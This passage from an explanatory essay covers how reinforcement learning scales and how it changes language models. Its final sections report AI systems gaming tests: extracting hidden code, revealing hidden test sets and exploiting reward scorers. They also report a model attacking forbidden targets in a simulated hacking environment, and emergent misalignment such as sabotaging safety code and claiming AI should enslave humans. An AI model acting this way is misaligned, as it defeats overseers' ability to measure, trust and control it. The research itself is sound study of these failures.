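Ord is more pessimistic, citing graphs that OpenAI published for its o1 and o3 reasoning models. When OpenAI used 100 times as much RL compute, o1's score on AIME rose from about 33% to 66%. Letting the trained model think for 100 times as long raised its score more, from about 20% to 80%. Ord concludes that matching that rise through RL would take 10,000 times as much compute. This is consistent with a later graph, in which the score rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold from early o1 training to o3.

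He then compares RL with pretraining. Earlier estimates suggest that 100 times as much pretraining has about the same effect as 1,000 times as much thinking. On that basis, a gain the size of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much RL.

Scaling up RL adds little to total training compute while RL is a small part of it. If a developer raises RL from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, the total grows by only about 9%. Once RL equals pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. In October 2025, Ord therefore expected that the leading developers' next tenfold increase would be the last to add little to the total.

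The two analyses imply very different rates of improvement. In Khatri and colleagues' formula, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes $16^{1/B}$ times as much compute, which is a factor of 4 if $B$ is 2. Ord's factor of 10,000 corresponds to a $B$ of about 0.3, assuming that scores can range from 0 to 100%. Part of the difference may come from the tests, because Khatri and colleagues drew their training and test problems from the same collection, while AIME was a separate test. Ord also had to estimate o1's slope from the picture because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis. Neither result gives a general rate for turning RL compute into ability.

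Critics of Ord's essay objected that longer thinking can't fully replace RL, because a model's score stops rising after a certain amount of thinking and RL may raise the level at which it stops. Ord agrees that RL makes longer thinking more useful, and considers this its main benefit. But the user must pay for the longer thinking on every task, whereas the developer pays for training only once.

Critics also questioned Ord's explanation that RL scales poorly because each rollout gives so little information. A method that always needs 10,000 times as much compute as another has the same slope on a logarithmic graph, shifted to the right. The slope is flatter only if RL becomes less efficient as training continues. Rollouts that get longer during training would roughly halve the slope. Ord accepted that the lack of information didn't fully explain his measurements. One critic guessed that each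 tenfold increase in pretraining is worth a 30- to 100-fold increase in RL, compared with Ord's 1,000-fold. A gain worth 100 times as much pretraining would then take between 1,000 and 10,000 times as much RL, compared with a million times on Ord's estimate.

Even if RL scales badly, developers may spend heavily on it to teach skills that recorded text hardly covers, such as using a particular set of tools. The best split of a budget depends on which abilities the developer wants, as well as on how quickly performance in mathematics improves with more RL.

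### The same model before and after RL

Comparing one model before and after RL is a more direct test. Researchers have done this with small agents, such as the terminal agents that improved under GRPO. OpenAI's account of Astra instead compares it with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is much better at finding and exploiting security flaws, but its advantage could come from pretraining, RL or both. Rising benchmark scores have the same limitation because they reflect every stage of training.

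In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT before and after 200 steps of GRPO on mathematics problems. Both models improved at mathematics. On many other subjects, one model improved while the other got worse, even though both had trained on the same problems, so the effects of RL depended heavily on the starting model.

The clearest gain outside mathematics was on BoxNet, a reasoning task that the Qwen model rarely solved before RL. RL raised its pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. In mathematics, RL more often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, the pattern at issue in the earlier dispute over whether RL adds new abilities.

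They also had a language model classify the strategies the Qwen model used in 16 answers to each of 240 questions, for example separating exhaustive search from algebra. RL reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy that had not appeared in the 16 answers to the same question before RL. In one programming task, all 16 answers before RL compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 answers after RL used a faster binary search.

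Some of these strategies may only look new. If the original model used a strategy in 5% of its answers, a sample of 16 answers would miss it 44% of the time. Cheng and colleagues interpret their results mainly as a change in how often the model chooses strategies it already had. Choosing one of three strategies takes at most 1.6 bits of information, but this change could still make a large difference because the choice comes early and determines most of what follows.

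Supervised training also changed the models, and often did more damage. Cheng and colleagues trained both on 40,000 worked solutions by Qwen3-32B. The Gemma model got worse on every test outside mathematics, while the Qwen model improved on some tests of knowledge and planning. The researchers suggest that the solutions suited the Qwen model better because a model from the same family wrote them. In their mathematical model of training, RL favours every strategy that earns reward and keeps the model's original preferences among them, while supervised training favours only the strategies that the teacher demonstrated.

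Adding feedback doesn't always improve RL for agents. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026) tested GRPO with and without denser feedback from self-distillation. Across twelve combinations of model and task, GRPO alone averaged 49.7, while the combined method averaged 43.1 and took about 16% longer. Since denser feedback made these agents worse, sparse reward was evidently not their only limitation.

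These public experiments used far less compute than the RL behind a leading agent. The twelve GRPO runs used about 70 GPU-hours each, and the main experiments in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averaged about 100 per run. R1-Zero's single run used about a thousand times as many. Outsiders who can inspect only the smaller experiments could therefore easily miss an ability that appears only after long RL.

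### How conduct affects measured ability

Cheating can also change how able an agent appears. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. When METR tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent setup (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it used intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden set of tests.

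The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these estimates a robust measurement. The highest is more than 20 times the lowest, for the same model and the same attempts. A developer who compared models only by their final test results could therefore mistake a greater tendency to cheat for greater ability.

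METR's result doesn't show what caused the cheating. RL is a plausible cause, because a reward from automatic tests can teach a policy to exploit the tests. But METR did not compare the model before and after RL, and it notes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

OpenAI later reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra behaved very differently when given very difficult hacking tasks in a simulated environment. OpenAI had added tempting targets to the surrounding security systems that the models were not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards used in the public product, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never tried.

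Such a change need not take much information. By the same KL calculation as for learning a new task, a policy that leaves the forbidden targets alone in 44% of rollouts is only about 1.2 bits per rollout from one that always does. RL could supply enough feedback for that even with one pass-or-fail mark per attempt. But the comparison doesn't show that RL caused the improvement, because Astra is a different model and OpenAI attributes its better conduct to several kinds of work, including changes to pretraining and more careful grading during RL.

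### Learning to cheat, and what else comes with it

When DeepSeek used a second model to score how helpful answers were, the model it was training with RL learned to exploit the scorer's biases. Its scores rose while its performance on complex reasoning got worse. The damage was fairly closely related to what the reward measured, but other experiments have found much broader effects.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported such an experiment in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The researchers first continued a model's pretraining on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by RL on real programming tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in ways that RL had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage code for AI safety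 research.

RL was important here because it turned something the model had read about into a habit. But the model had first learned about it through prediction, so the experiment doesn't show that reward alone would have produced the same result.

Broad misbehaviour doesn't require RL either. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, using only supervised learning, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't warn the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Some answers claimed that AI should enslave humans.

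Both groups also found that the context of the bad behaviour mattered a great deal. When Betley and colleagues changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, the model still learned to write the same code but did not develop the wider misbehaviour. When Anthropic's researchers told their model during RL that cheating was acceptable in those tasks, it continued to cheat, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. A model seems to learn something about what kind of assistant it is from what it does in training, whether it is copying an example or repeating an action that earned reward.

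The methods differ more in how easily a developer can prevent the problem. Before supervised training starts, a developer can inspect the examples and remove bad ones. In RL, the policy produces its own examples during training. There can be too many for people to read (even the short runs by Cheng and colleagues each generated about 1.6 million answers), so developers have to rely on automatic checks to catch cheating before the reward reinforces it.
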